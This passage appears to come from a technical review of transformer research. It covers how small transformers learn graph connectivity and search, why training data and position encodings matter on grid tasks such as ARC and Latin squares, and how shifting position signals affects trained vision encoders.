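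To process the 57th rotation, the model has to locate the 57th item in the input, and to update a record, it has to find the latest of several entries for the same thing. Neither operation extends reliably to greater lengths. To solve the first problem, Kraus and colleagues put a unique marker, called a signpost, next to every input item and repeat it in the chain, so that the model finds the item by matching markers instead of counting positions. To solve the second, the chain notes each change in a record from old value to new. The current value is then the one that the record has entered more often than it has left, which a model can find by counting, without looking for the latest entry. They proved that, with both methods and a supply of markers that grows with the problem, transformers can learn to imitate any computer program at any length, again under the idealised account of training.

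They also trained small models of 25 million parameters on chains of thought for problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On reordering five objects, a non-solvable task, signposts let the models generalise to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved this further. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed beyond the training length, while the version that records changes worked up to twice that length. Parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem did not rule out success there, and the format of the chain made the difference. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that a written chain combined with a position signal that favours recent tokens gave perfect accuracy on parity at lengths not seen in training. A real model has a limited context, so it needs only finitely many markers. For a walk given in words, numbering the moves and repeating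 each number in the chain would be enough.

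## Connectedness: what depth allows and what training finds

To decide whether a path connects A to B, a network has to combine many local links into one answer. Long before transformers existed, researchers asked whether a parallel machine can do this. The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, runs many small tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that no such machine can tell whether a figure is in one piece if each test covers only a region of limited diameter.

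Their proof compares four figures that differ only at their two ends. The figures can be drawn with three long horizontal bars, one above another. A short stroke at the left end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and so does a second stroke at the right end. If both strokes go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If one stroke goes to the top bar and the other to the bottom, all three bars form a single connected S.

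With both strokes at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the total must fall short of the threshold, say by 1. Moving either stroke alone connects the figure, so the tests near that stroke's end must raise the total by more than 1. No test covers both ends, so moving both strokes raises the total by both amounts, and the machine classifies the figure as connected although the top bar is now detached. Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that cover a limited number of points anywhere in the picture.

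The proof doesn't apply to transformers, because attention compares tokens at any distance and each layer works on the results of the one before. Whether a transformer succeeds depends on how many layers the task needs and whether training finds a method that works.

### Counting walks

A graph is a set of nodes, such as rooms, with links between some of them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. It helps to put a 1 on the diagonal too, which treats staying put as a step. For three rooms in a row and a fourth room without a door:

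$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&0\\1&2&2&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $A^2$ is $\sum_m A_{im}A_{mj}$. Each term is 1 if one can step from $i$ to $m$ and then from $m$ to $j$, so the entry counts the two-step walks from $i$ to $j$. There is one such walk from room 1 to room 3 and two from room 1 to room 2 (move then wait, or wait then move). $A^k$ likewise counts walks of $k$ steps, and because waiting is allowed, its entry is positive exactly when $j$ is at most $k$ steps from $i$. In a graph of $n$ nodes, two nodes are therefore connected exactly when their entry in $A^{n-1}$ is positive. The entries between room 4 and the other rooms are 0 in every power of $A$.

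In some graph neural networks, nodes exchange messages only along links, so information travels one link per layer and needs nine layers to cross a row of ten rooms. Attention can pass information directly between nodes that aren't linked. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) attributes the advantage of transformers on connectedness problems to this ability, which means their depth need only grow with the logarithm of the graph's size.

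### How one layer triples the distance

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found the exact reach of a simplified transformer. Each token stands for a node, and its vector $h$ starts out as the node's row of the adjacency matrix plus a marker that identifies the node. A layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)=\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h\,W h^\top)\,h$$

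where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A single matrix thus takes the place of separate queries and keys, and ReLU and division by $n$ take the place of the softmax. There is no feed-forward network. Each layer appends its result to the token's vector instead of adding it, which keeps the contributions of the layers apart. At the end the network adds up the parts, and a positive score for a pair of nodes means "connected".

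Suppose that $W$ is the identity and that the vectors hold the rows of $A^m$, so each node's row marks every node within $m$ steps. The attention score of nodes $i$ and $k$ is the dot product of their rows. It is positive if some node lies within $m$ steps of both, so $i$ and $k$ are at most $2m$ steps apart. Node $i$ then adds up the rows of all such nodes $k$, each of which marks the nodes within $m$ steps of $k$. The layer therefore outputs $A^m A^m A^m = A^{3m}$.

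The reach therefore triples with each layer, from 1 step to 3, then 9, then 27. In a row of 28 rooms, the vector of room 1 initially marks rooms 1 and 2. After one layer it reaches room 4, after two layers room 10, and after three layers room 28. Two layers can handle a row of 10 rooms, whose ends are 9 steps apart, but not a row of 11.

Ye and colleagues proved that $L$ layers can be exact on every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ steps apart. They also proved that, whatever non-negative weights the network has, it makes a mistake on some graph with a longest distance of $3^L+1$. This holds if the graph has at least $\frac73\cdot3^L+2$ nodes, which is 23 for two layers and 65 for three. Because the weights are non-negative, later layers can't cancel a positive score, so if an attention score ever links two separate pieces of a graph, the mistake survives to the output.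 Otherwise, each layer can at most triple the reach, and the network misses a connected pair that is one step too far apart.

Real transformers have negative weights, so the converse doesn't strictly cover them. When Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights in training, the limit still appeared. A simplified two-layer network on 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate only for pairs of nodes within 9 steps of each other, and a simplified three-layer network on 64-node graphs only for pairs within 27 steps. A standard two-layer transformer was also limited to 9 steps.

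The general theory gives a looser bound. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), proved that a transformer with $d$ layers can decide connectivity on any graph with at most $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. With 40 layers, this covers graphs of up to 1,024 nodes, and each doubling of that limit takes two more layers. They also note that no fixed depth is enough for graphs of every size if, as most theorists believe, the problem lies outside TC⁰.

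### Two chains and two cliques

Ye and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, showing each graph once. Each possible link was present with probability 0.08. A prediction counted as correct only if all 400 entries of the answer table were right. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. There are more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs on 20 nodes, so the networks can't have memorised the answers.

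The next tests used two kinds of graph that random sampling practically never produces, two separate chains of ten nodes and two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every pair is linked). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. The measure is strict, since a single wrong entry makes the whole graph count as wrong, but two layers have enough capacity for both kinds of graph. The ends of a chain are 9 steps apart, exactly the capacity of two layers, and every distance within a clique is 1. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings didn't help.

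### The degree shortcut

The explanation is that a simpler method competes with the walk counting. The names of the nodes carry no information, so Ye and colleagues considered weights that treat all nodes alike. They proved that each $n\times n$ block of $W$ must then be a weighted sum of the identity matrix $I$ and the all-ones matrix $J$. The $I$ part compares the rows of two nodes entry by entry, which is the walk counting described above. The $J$ part multiplies the sums of the two rows, and each sum is the node's degree (its number of links) plus 1. This part therefore gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many links, whether or not a path joins them.

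Guessing that two nodes are connected when both have many links works fairly well in random graphs, because such nodes tend to belong to the same large piece. In two cliques of ten nodes, every node has nine links, so the guess is "connected" for every pair, including the 100 pairs with one node in each clique. A node inside a chain has two links, which is still more than the average of about 1.5 in the training graphs.

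The trained networks must have combined both methods. Training graphs contain an average of about 0.75 isolated pairs, meaning two nodes linked only to each other. A network that only counted links couldn't distinguish such a pair from two nodes with one link each at the edge of the large piece, so it would often get the table wrong.

The training data determine how the mixture ends up. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the probability that the network assigns to "nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected", and let $D_{ij}\ge 0$ be the amount by which a slightly stronger $J$ part would raise the score of that pair. The resulting change in the training error, averaged over the training graphs, is proportional to

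$$\sum_{\text{unconnected}}D_{ij}\;-\;\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}$$

Training shrinks the shortcut if this quantity is positive and strengthens it if the quantity is negative. The factor for a connected pair is about 0.01 when the network rates the pair at 0.99, and 99 when it rates the pair at 0.01. Connected pairs within reach soon stop affecting the shortcut, because walk counting identifies them as connected. Walk counting gives connected pairs beyond reach a score of 0, so their factor stays large until the shortcut raises the score. A connected graph has no unconnected pairs, which would otherwise push training to shrink the shortcut.

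This explains the two phases that Ye and colleagues observed in a one-layer network on eight nodes. Both parts grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, and then the shortcut declined. Their theorem that the shortcut dies out completely holds if the first sum outweighs the second, so experiments are needed to find out how often that happens in practice.

The theory also fits the 20-node experiment imperfectly. The clearest case for the shortcut is a connected graph with long distances, but a random graph with these settings has about four nodes without any link, so it is hardly ever connected. Most of the training signal favouring the shortcut must have come from long paths inside one piece of a disconnected graph, where the shortcut is also penalised.

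### Choosing the training graphs

On this account, the remedy is to remove the graphs that the network is too shallow to solve. Ye and colleagues trained the same standard two-layer transformer again, this time only on random graphs with no distance above 9, and it now generalised to the two chains and to the two cliques. In the one-layer network, a similar restriction brought the share of the weights devoted to walk counting close to 100%. A few graphs beyond the network's capacity did little harm, and networks still solved two chains perfectly as long as that share stayed above roughly 90%.

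The training data also had to include graphs at the limit of the network's capacity, which is 3 steps for one layer. When the training graphs had distances of up to 2, the network solved small test chains but failed on slightly longer ones. With distances of up to 3 it did well on both, and with distances of up to 4 it did poorly on both.

This probably explains why extra layers didn't fix the failure in the original experiment. Three layers can handle paths of up to 27 steps, and no path in a graph of 20 nodes is longer than 19, so every training graph was within the network's capacity. But random graphs rarely contain long paths, so a deeper network gets few training examples near its limit. The remedy requires measuring distances in the training data, which is easy for generated graphs but hard for ordinary text.

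### From a table to a place

Connectedness is a spatial relation, but the input to these networks contained no geometry. Renumbering the rooms leaves the problem unchanged, so a network may solve it perfectly without representing left, right or distance in metres. The number of nodes is also fixed, because the first weight matrix has one row for each column of the table. A network trained on 20 nodes can't accept a graph with 21. The chains and cliques therefore tested new arrangements of the same size, and the results don't show how the networks would handle larger maps.

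When a maze is given as a picture or typed in characters, a network must first build the table of links between cells. In a 10 by 10 maze read row by row, it has to check for a wall between each cell and the cells 1 and 10 tokens away, which depends on the position signal. Small transformers can learn this step. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) identified internal features in trained networks that jointly encode single links, such as the one between cells (4,4) and (4,5).

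Once the table exists, the transformer needs few layers. Five are enough for a 10 by 10 maze, where the longest possible path has 99 steps, and nine are enough for a 100 by 100 maze, where it has 9,999. Width is more of a constraint, because in this construction each cell's vector needs an entry for every other cell. For the larger maze, that means at least 10,000 numbers per token.

### Searching a list of links

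Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used an input closer to text. The network receives a list of one-way links in random order, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

Random graphs were poor training material here too, though for a different reason: most have a look-ahead of only 1 or 2. A six-layer network trained on 883 million random-graph examples did badly even at a look-ahead of 5. With training data spread evenly over all look-aheads up to 20, it was nearly perfect on every type of graph tested. When the training data only went up to a look-ahead of 12, the network could solve problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14 but no longer ones.

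To find out how the network worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and input tokens and recorded which changes affected the answer. Each node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets, so they can at most double in size per layer. The network didn't always merge the largest sets available. According to Saparov and colleagues, its reach ended soon after the longest look-ahead in training because it had more layers than the training examples required.

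With eight layers, the chance that training succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Using larger networks, adding rotary encoding and having the model write out intermediate steps did not solve this.

Ordinary language-model training adds another obstacle because it trains the model to predict every token of the path. Suppose several separate arms lead away from a start node, the goal lies at the end of one of them, and the model has to write out that arm. Choosing the first node requires search, but each later token only requires looking up the next link. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that nearly all of the training signal therefore goes into learning the look-up. Transformers can learn the task when training uses a modified objective that covers several tokens at once, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically;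 it is unclear why* (2025).

Theory published in November 2026 is more encouraging about written steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied depth-first search, which follows links until it gets stuck, then goes back to the last junction with an unexplored branch. A two-layer transformer can carry out this search by writing one step at a time. The first layer copies each link's starting node onto the token for its end node, and the second can then look up an unvisited neighbour of the current node. With $k\ge3$ layers, the network can also look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead at each move, for example 9 steps with six layers.

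Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer network can learn this method from suitable training data and then apply it correctly to new graphs. The data have to be curated, which agrees with the experiments. The network needs only two layers, but it may have to write a long trace, since a search of a 100-node graph can take up to 198 moves.

Large models start to fail well before such lengths. The reasoning models tested in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) lost accuracy as look-ahead grew, and also on long simple chains, where each node has only one successor and no search is needed. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 models, which newer releases have since replaced, on real-world graphs in long prompts. When asked whether one node could be reached from another 16 or more steps away, most answered "no" almost regardless of the graph. A method that can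 follow only a limited number of steps would be expected to make this error, whereas the degree shortcut would produce false "yes" answers. But a long prompt also makes individual links harder to find, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause.

### Reading connections off coordinates

A network can sometimes avoid search by assigning each node a location. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers, each on a single graph of 50 to 800 nodes. The input was only the names of two nodes, and the label was whether a path leads from one to the other. The network had to infer the graph's structure from many such examples and then answer for pairs it had not been trained on.

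In one case the nodes formed a grid in which every link led right or down. A path then runs from $u$ to $v$ exactly when neither coordinate of $v$ is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of $u$, so a network that learns two suitable coordinates per node can detect paths by comparing them. Transformers learned such grids well, and did better in two dimensions than in four or five. They struggled when the graph consisted of many separate chains.

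Separate chains fit a two-dimensional layout but not a one-dimensional one, so Roy and Saparov's explanation that they don't fit a low-dimensional layout holds only for a single dimension. For example, the chains A→B→C and D→E→F fit in two dimensions with A, B and C at (0,3), (1,4) and (2,5), and D, E and F at (3,0), (4,1) and (5,2). Both coordinates increase along each chain, while between the chains one coordinate is always larger and the other smaller, so comparing coordinates gives the right answer for every pair. The same arrangement works for any number of chains. The difficulty therefore seems to be finding the layout through training. Making the chains longer while keeping their number fixed helped the networks more than making the networks larger.

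## Training small transformers on grids

A network given a grid rather than a table of links between cells has to infer which cells are neighbours. Researchers measure how much the position signal helps by changing only how the network receives positions, while keeping the task and training data fixed. The effect ranges from less than one percentage point to more than sixty, depending on the task's demands and the other information available to the network.

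### Coloured grids and a hidden rule

Many of these experiments use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle contains two to four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. In one puzzle, the output contains a grey diagonal, which starts at the top left if the input has two colours and at the top right if it has three. Other rules reflect a pattern or make objects fall.

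Each ARC task has its own rule, so ARC tests whether a system can handle a new rule. Michael Hodel's generator, RE-ARC, covers the 400 public training tasks and produces any number of new grid pairs that follow a given task's rule. Researchers can use it to run an easier test of whether a network learns one rule from many examples.

### A million examples of each rule

Li and colleagues generated a million input-output pairs for each of the 400 tasks and trained a separate three-layer network on each task. Each cell was one token. The network received the whole input grid and produced the output cell by cell in reading order. They tested each network on 1,000 further pairs from the same generator, allowing one attempt at each.

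The baseline, a plain vision transformer that read the cells row by row, solved 18% of the test pairs. Many of its answers had the wrong size, such as 19 cells for a grid of 20. Li and colleagues suspected the padding, the filler tokens that bring all inputs to the same length. The baseline added them after the last cell, so the number of tokens between a cell and the one below it varied with the width of the grid. The team therefore extended every grid to the maximum size with filler cells before reading it row by row, which made this distance the same in every example.

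This created a new error, in which the networks coloured in the whole extended grid and ignored the true edges, although in one such answer every cell inside those edges was right. Attention had skipped the filler, as it usually does with text. Li and colleagues let attention include it and added border tokens. One kind marked the end of each row, and three others marked the right edge, bottom edge and corner of the real grid. Because every cell now had fixed coordinates, they could also replace the learned table of positions with sines and cosines of row and column.

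With all these changes, the networks solved 66% of the test pairs. Removing only the border tokens lowered the solve rate by 4.6 points on a sample of 100 tasks. Most of the 48-point gain therefore came from the padding and the two-dimensional encoding, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

About a tenth of the tasks remained almost unsolved, especially those with holes, concave shapes or grids inside grids. One task asks for the largest rectangle in a multicoloured picture. Li and colleagues plotted the attention of the last layer and found that the heads picked out cells by colour. No head distinguished a green cell inside the rectangle from a green cell one row away, outside it.

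They made three further changes. One gave the network control over how much position counts. Instead of simply adding the cell's vector and the position vector, the network multiplies each of their entries by a learned weight:

$$h=\alpha\odot E_{\text{cell}}+\beta\odot E_{\text{position}}$$

On ten tasks this raised the average from 71.8% to 73.3%.

Another change was a relative encoding adapted from ALiBi, a method for text that lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. On grids, the distance between two cells is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. The penalty grows at one rate for cells earlier in reading order and at another for later cells. The neighbours to the right and below are both one step away and both later, so they get the same penalty. The encoding thus provides distance, while the sines and cosines provide direction.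 Distance seems to be the information the networks lacked, since a variant with separate rates for up, down, left and right did slightly worse on 50 tasks (78.1% against 79.5%).

For tasks about objects, Li and colleagues used standard image software to draw a box around each object. They numbered the boxes and used part of each cell's position vector to encode the number of its box.

The full design solved 75% of the test pairs, and at least 95% of them on more than half of the tasks. On the 100-task sample, removing the relative encoding lowered the score by about 18 points, more than removing either of the other two changes, and left the networks worse than they had been with none of the three. Li and colleagues explain that the object number takes up room in the position vector that used to hold row and column, and that the relative encoding makes up for the loss.

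The 75% was measured on grids from the same generator as the training grids, so it doesn't show whether the networks can cope with larger grids or a different format. ARC was built to test the ability to handle different rules, but a network trained on one rule can't attempt another, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They also conclude that the plain vision transformer has an "inherent representational deficiency", which goes further than their evidence. On ten tasks, their own best design solved 73% of the test pairs after training on a million pairs, 0.5% after 500,000 and almost none after fewer. They attribute this to the size of the network. But the main networks went through their data only once, and if the smaller runs did the same, half the data also meant half the training steps. The jump suggests that networks can show little progress for a long time and then improve quickly, so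 the plain network might have succeeded with more training. The experiment shows that two-dimensional position signals make grid rules much quicker to learn, but not that a network without them is unable to represent the rules.

### Discovering rows and columns

Li and colleagues supplied the rows and columns. A network with a learned table of positions has to learn them from the training data, and whether it does can depend on the size of the random numbers that fill the table before training. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, tested this on 4 by 4 Latin squares, grids in which each of four symbols occurs once in every row and column. They trained four-layer networks on 8,000 partly filled grids, each presented as 16 tokens, to name the symbol that belonged in a marked cell. The test puzzles differed substantially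 from all the training puzzles.

The network could fit the training puzzles with every learned table, but its accuracy on new puzzles depended on $\sigma$, the spread of the table's starting values. Accuracy was 96% at $\sigma=0.2$, 89% at the default of $\sigma=1$ and 38% at $\sigma=2$. Ito and colleagues had predicted this from theory about simpler networks. Large random vectors already give each cell a distinctive label, so training can memorise the answers and leave the labels largely unchanged. Small vectors distinguish the cells only weakly at first, so training has to build labels, and these suit the rule.

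To check this, they rotated each learned table to match the sines and cosines of row and column as closely as possible. The smaller the remaining distance, the better the network did on new puzzles, with a correlation of −0.98. However, accuracy was slightly lower with the smallest starting values ($\sigma=0.1$) than at $\sigma=0.2$, which Ito and colleagues attributed to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights.

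The layout that these networks discovered is also incomplete. The Latin square rule can reveal which cells share a row or a column, but not that row 2 lies between rows 1 and 3, because swapping two rows of a Latin square gives another Latin square. A rule such as "copy the colour of the cell below" would also reveal the order of the rows.

Ito and colleagues also compared eight position signals on the same puzzles, with 15 training runs for each. Guessing would give 25%.

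| Position signal | Accuracy on new puzzles | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines of row and column | 97.7% | 7.3 |
| Learned table, $\sigma=0.2$ | 95.6% | 3.9 |
| Relative, along the sequence | 92.0% | 4.2 |
| Random fixed vectors | 88.8% | 4.6 |
| Rotary, along the sequence | 80.5% | 11.5 |
| Sines and cosines along the sequence | 78.1% | 18.5 |
| None | 33.4% | 2.0 |
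| None, with a causal mask | 31.4% | 4.2 |

Every network with a position signal reached nearly 100% on the training puzzles. The grid was always four cells wide, so "below" always meant "four tokens later", and encodings of sequence position contained all the information the task needs. Yet on puzzles outside the training set, sinusoidal encodings of sequence position did about 20 points worse than sinusoidal encodings of row and column, and their results varied widely from run to run. Several solutions fitted the training puzzles, and the position signal influenced which one training found.

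This may also explain part of a result from ARC. When Li and colleagues replaced their sines and cosines with a learned table, the average on ten tasks fell from about 72% to 40%. A table with smaller starting values might have done better, but they didn't report trying different starting sizes.

### One network for new rules

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, used ARC as Chollet intended, training a single vision transformer of 18 million weights on all 400 training tasks and testing it on 400 tasks with new rules. A learned token identifies the task. For each new task, the network first trains for about 70 seconds on the few example pairs and on rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of them. It then predicts the answer from 510 shifted and enlarged versions of the test grid and submits the two most frequent answers as its two attempts. The system, VARC, solved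 54.5% of the new tasks.

Hu and colleagues built up their model in steps, which shows where its score comes from. A version without their additions solved about 27% of tasks. Adding two-dimensional absolute and relative position encodings raised the score to 43.0%. Drawing each grid on a larger canvas of 64 by 64 cells and cutting the canvas into patches of 2 by 2 cells raised it to 45.4%. Placing the grid at a random spot on the canvas during training raised it to 48.3%. Enlarging the grid by a random whole number, so that each cell becomes a block of identical cells, raised it to the final 54.5%.

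Replacing the two-dimensional rotary encoding in the finished system with a one-dimensional one lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. The canvas is always 32 patches wide, so the patch directly below another is always 32 tokens later, and the absolute encoding was apparently still two-dimensional. Placing grids at random positions during training also teaches the model part of what a relative encoding builds in, that a rule holds wherever the grid lies. The position encoding therefore matters less when the format is fixed and the training data already vary the position.

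Voting accounts for much of the final figure. The network answered 35.9% of the tasks correctly from a single version of the grid. The vote raised this to 49.8%, and the second attempt added the rest.

On other tasks the choice of encoding matters even less. In *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026), a network that recognises words in photographs averaged 86.5% with one-dimensional rotary encoding, 86.8% with two-dimensional rotary encoding and 85.9% with no encoding. A word is nearly one-dimensional, and each patch already reveals a good deal about its letter. For vision, *A Circular Argument* reports that a rotary variant whose scores depend on absolute position, not just the offset between patches, trained as well as variants that use only the offset.

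Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, studied a task between these extremes. An agent in a 6 by 6 grid must carry out commands such as pulling a blue circle that shares a row with a small green square. They gave the model one token per cell, tagged with its row and column, in place of a convolutional network's summary of the grid. This change alone raised average accuracy on the held-out kinds of command only from 69.9% to 70.7%. But removing the per-cell tokens from the finished system, which also had extra self-attention layers and a clearer description of each cell, lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 77.8%. When they added the number of the target cell to the command, accuracy reached 99.9%, which shows that the difficulty was in finding the object from its relations to others rather than in walking to it.

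### New digits and longer sequences

A position signal can also cause a failure that seems unrelated to position. In *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers*, Nam, Abdool and colleagues (2022) trained three-layer transformers on 6 by 6 Sudoku. The networks had to apply a technique called the hidden single, in which a digit must go in a certain cell because no other cell in the same row, column or box can take it. Each network received every cell with its coordinates, and a text prompt that named the cell, the digit and the row, column or box to check. It wrote a verdict on each of the other cells before answering yes or no.

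In one version, the target cells were in four of the six rows during training and in the other two during testing. In another, training contained no hidden singles along columns. In a third, training used four of the six digits. Networks trained only on hidden singles barely exceeded the 50% expected from guessing.

Nam and colleagues then added two simpler exercises, checking which cells in a row, column or box are full and checking whether a given cell can take a given digit. Both exercises covered all rows, columns and digits. The networks now did well on the new rows and on columns. Their training had covered the parts everywhere, and they only had to combine them in new places.

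Results on the held-out digits were still near chance, although the exercises had included them. The networks checked the right cells but misjudged the empty ones. Nam and colleagues traced the problem to the text prompt. In the exercise about whether a cell can take a digit, the digit came earlier in the prompt than in the hidden-single task. The networks had learned to use the held-out digits only at the earlier position.

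Padding the exercise so that the digit stood in the same place in both, and lengthening it to match, raised accuracy to 94.4%. Replacing the text's absolute position encoding also raised accuracy without padding, to 95.5% with ALiBi and 92.3% with position labels drawn at random in increasing order. The grid's row and column coordinates already worked before these changes.

When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared position encodings on longer inputs, ALiBi ranked in the middle, behind T5's relative encoding and no encoding at all. With T5's encoding or none, the attention heads attended to both near and distant tokens. With ALiBi they attended more to recent tokens, and with rotary or sinusoidal encodings they showed no clear preference. Although the rotary score depends on position only through the offset between tokens, the trained rotary networks behaved more like those with absolute positions.

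The success of networks without positional encoding doesn't carry over to grids. The same design, with a causal mask and no position signal, did worst on the Latin squares of Ito and colleagues, solving only 56% of its training puzzles. Tasks such as copying or sorting depend on order along the sequence, which a causal mask reveals. On a grid, the network must also convert that order into rows and columns.

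*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that transformers still have difficulty with sequences many times longer than those in training, even when encodings and training are carefully tuned. It describes a workaround for Sudoku. The model writes its reasoning in segments and passes only a summary from each segment to the next, so each segment stays about as long as those in training while the total reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer.

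### The case for repeating a local step

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that better encodings will not solve this problem because global attention causes it. A network that can relate any two positions directly can also learn patterns that hold only at the lengths seen in training. Wei instead proposes that each cell in a grid should update from its neighbours alone, that the same rule should apply at every place and every step, and that the states should settle on discrete symbols so that small errors don't build up. These requirements describe a cellular automaton, and in Wei's design a small convolutional network learns its rule.

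After training on sequences of length 16, the network computed parity and added binary numbers exactly on sequences of up to a million bits. The parity network has 41 weights. The number of steps depends on the problem. Adding two random million-bit numbers took 22 steps, while a sum whose carry runs the whole length took 1,000,001.

The parity experiment is a weaker test than its sequence lengths suggest. Each cell has to output whether the number of ones so far is odd, which it can do by taking its left neighbour's answer and flipping it if its own bit is 1. This local rule has only four cases, and sequences of 16 bits contain all of them many times. Wei trained the network on single steps, giving it the correct next state of each cell. Once the network has the four cases right, its answer is correct at every length by induction, so testing it on a million bits adds little to testing it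 on 16. In most spatial problems, the correct intermediate state of every cell isn't available for training.

Wei also trained no transformer for comparison and relied on failures in earlier work, which don't show that global attention was the cause. The transformers of Liu and colleagues that wrote out their steps were also exact on longer parity sequences, and they too repeated one supervised step while still using attention. Wei's tasks are also all one-dimensional. Locality is a drawback on a grid because information moves only one cell per step, so a long path through a maze takes far more steps than it takes layers of attention.

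Experiments on ARC compare the two approaches more directly, and the results support combining them. *LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) kept VARC's canvas and its training on each new task, but repeated one block of layers several times with the same weights. In each layer, attention connects the whole grid, and a convolution then mixes each patch with its immediate neighbours. The network solved 60.1% of the new tasks with 3.8 million weights and 65.8% with 18 million, against 54.5% for VARC with 18 million. At every block size tested, the version with the convolution did better than attention alone.

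Purely local networks have done less well. *LoopSight* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a neural cellular automaton with 3.5 million weights at 48.8%, compared with 60.8% for its own run of the small LoopViT. The two systems differ in more than locality, so the gap is only weak evidence that locality hurts performance. Repetition brings smaller gains in some designs. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) raised the VARC result from 54.5% to 56.6% by separating the tokens that hold the rule from those that hold the grid, and repeated refinement raised it to 58.8%.

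Repeating a learned step doesn't guarantee that the answer stays right. When Wang and colleagues ran the small LoopViT for 1 to 24 rounds, its accuracy peaked at 12 and then declined, because further rounds spoiled grids that had been correct. Their remedy keeps a separate memory $f_n$ for the answer. In each round $n$, the network proposes new features $p_n$ and mixes them in:

$$f_n=\alpha_n\odot p_n+(1-\alpha_n)\odot f_{n-1}$$

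The weights $\alpha_n$ start at $1/n$, so the memory begins as a plain average of all proposals. The design forces the weights to keep shrinking at roughly that rate, so late rounds can correct the answer only a little. With this memory, a signal indicating the current round, and training on varying numbers of rounds, the small network solved 67.4% of the tasks and the largest 69.6%. The memory plays roughly the same role as Wei's discrete symbols in a cellular automaton, though it slows errors down instead of removing them.

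Recurrence alone also does not make a network generalise to new grid sizes. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two recurrent networks, HRM and TRM, that had learned to solve 9 by 9 Sudoku. Neither solved any 4 by 4 puzzles, which are far easier for people.

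## Changing the position signal inside trained vision models

Comparing networks trained with different encodings shows which encodings help a network find a rule, but not what a trained network uses its position signal for. Researchers test that by removing, scrambling or shifting the signal in a trained network without changing its weights. Shi and colleagues did this to 14 vision transformers, including CLIP (which learned from pictures with captions), SAM (which outlines objects) and three generations of DINO, among them the DINOv2 from the rotation benchmark.

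### Two crops of one picture

In the simplest test, Shi and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from one picture, the second starting one, two or three patches further along. The pixels in the overlap are identical, but a patch in column 5 of the first crop is in column 4, 3 or 2 of the second, so its position signal differs. They compared the encoder's two vectors for each shared patch using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In another run, they gave matching patches the same position in both crops.

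| Encoder | Encoding | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 3, positions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | absolute | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| CLIP | absolute | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP2 | absolute | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| SAM | absolute | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| BEiT | relative | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Swin | relative | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

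A similarity of 0.53 is low, since two DINOv2 patches two rows and two columns apart in the same picture have a similarity of 0.57. At a shift of three, a patch resembles its own copy less than a nearby patch does.

The type of encoding doesn't predict the result. SAM has an absolute encoding and is stable, while Swin has a relative one and does poorly. BEiT's near-perfect score means little because its vectors are almost the same everywhere. Neighbouring patches with different contents also have a similarity of 0.999.

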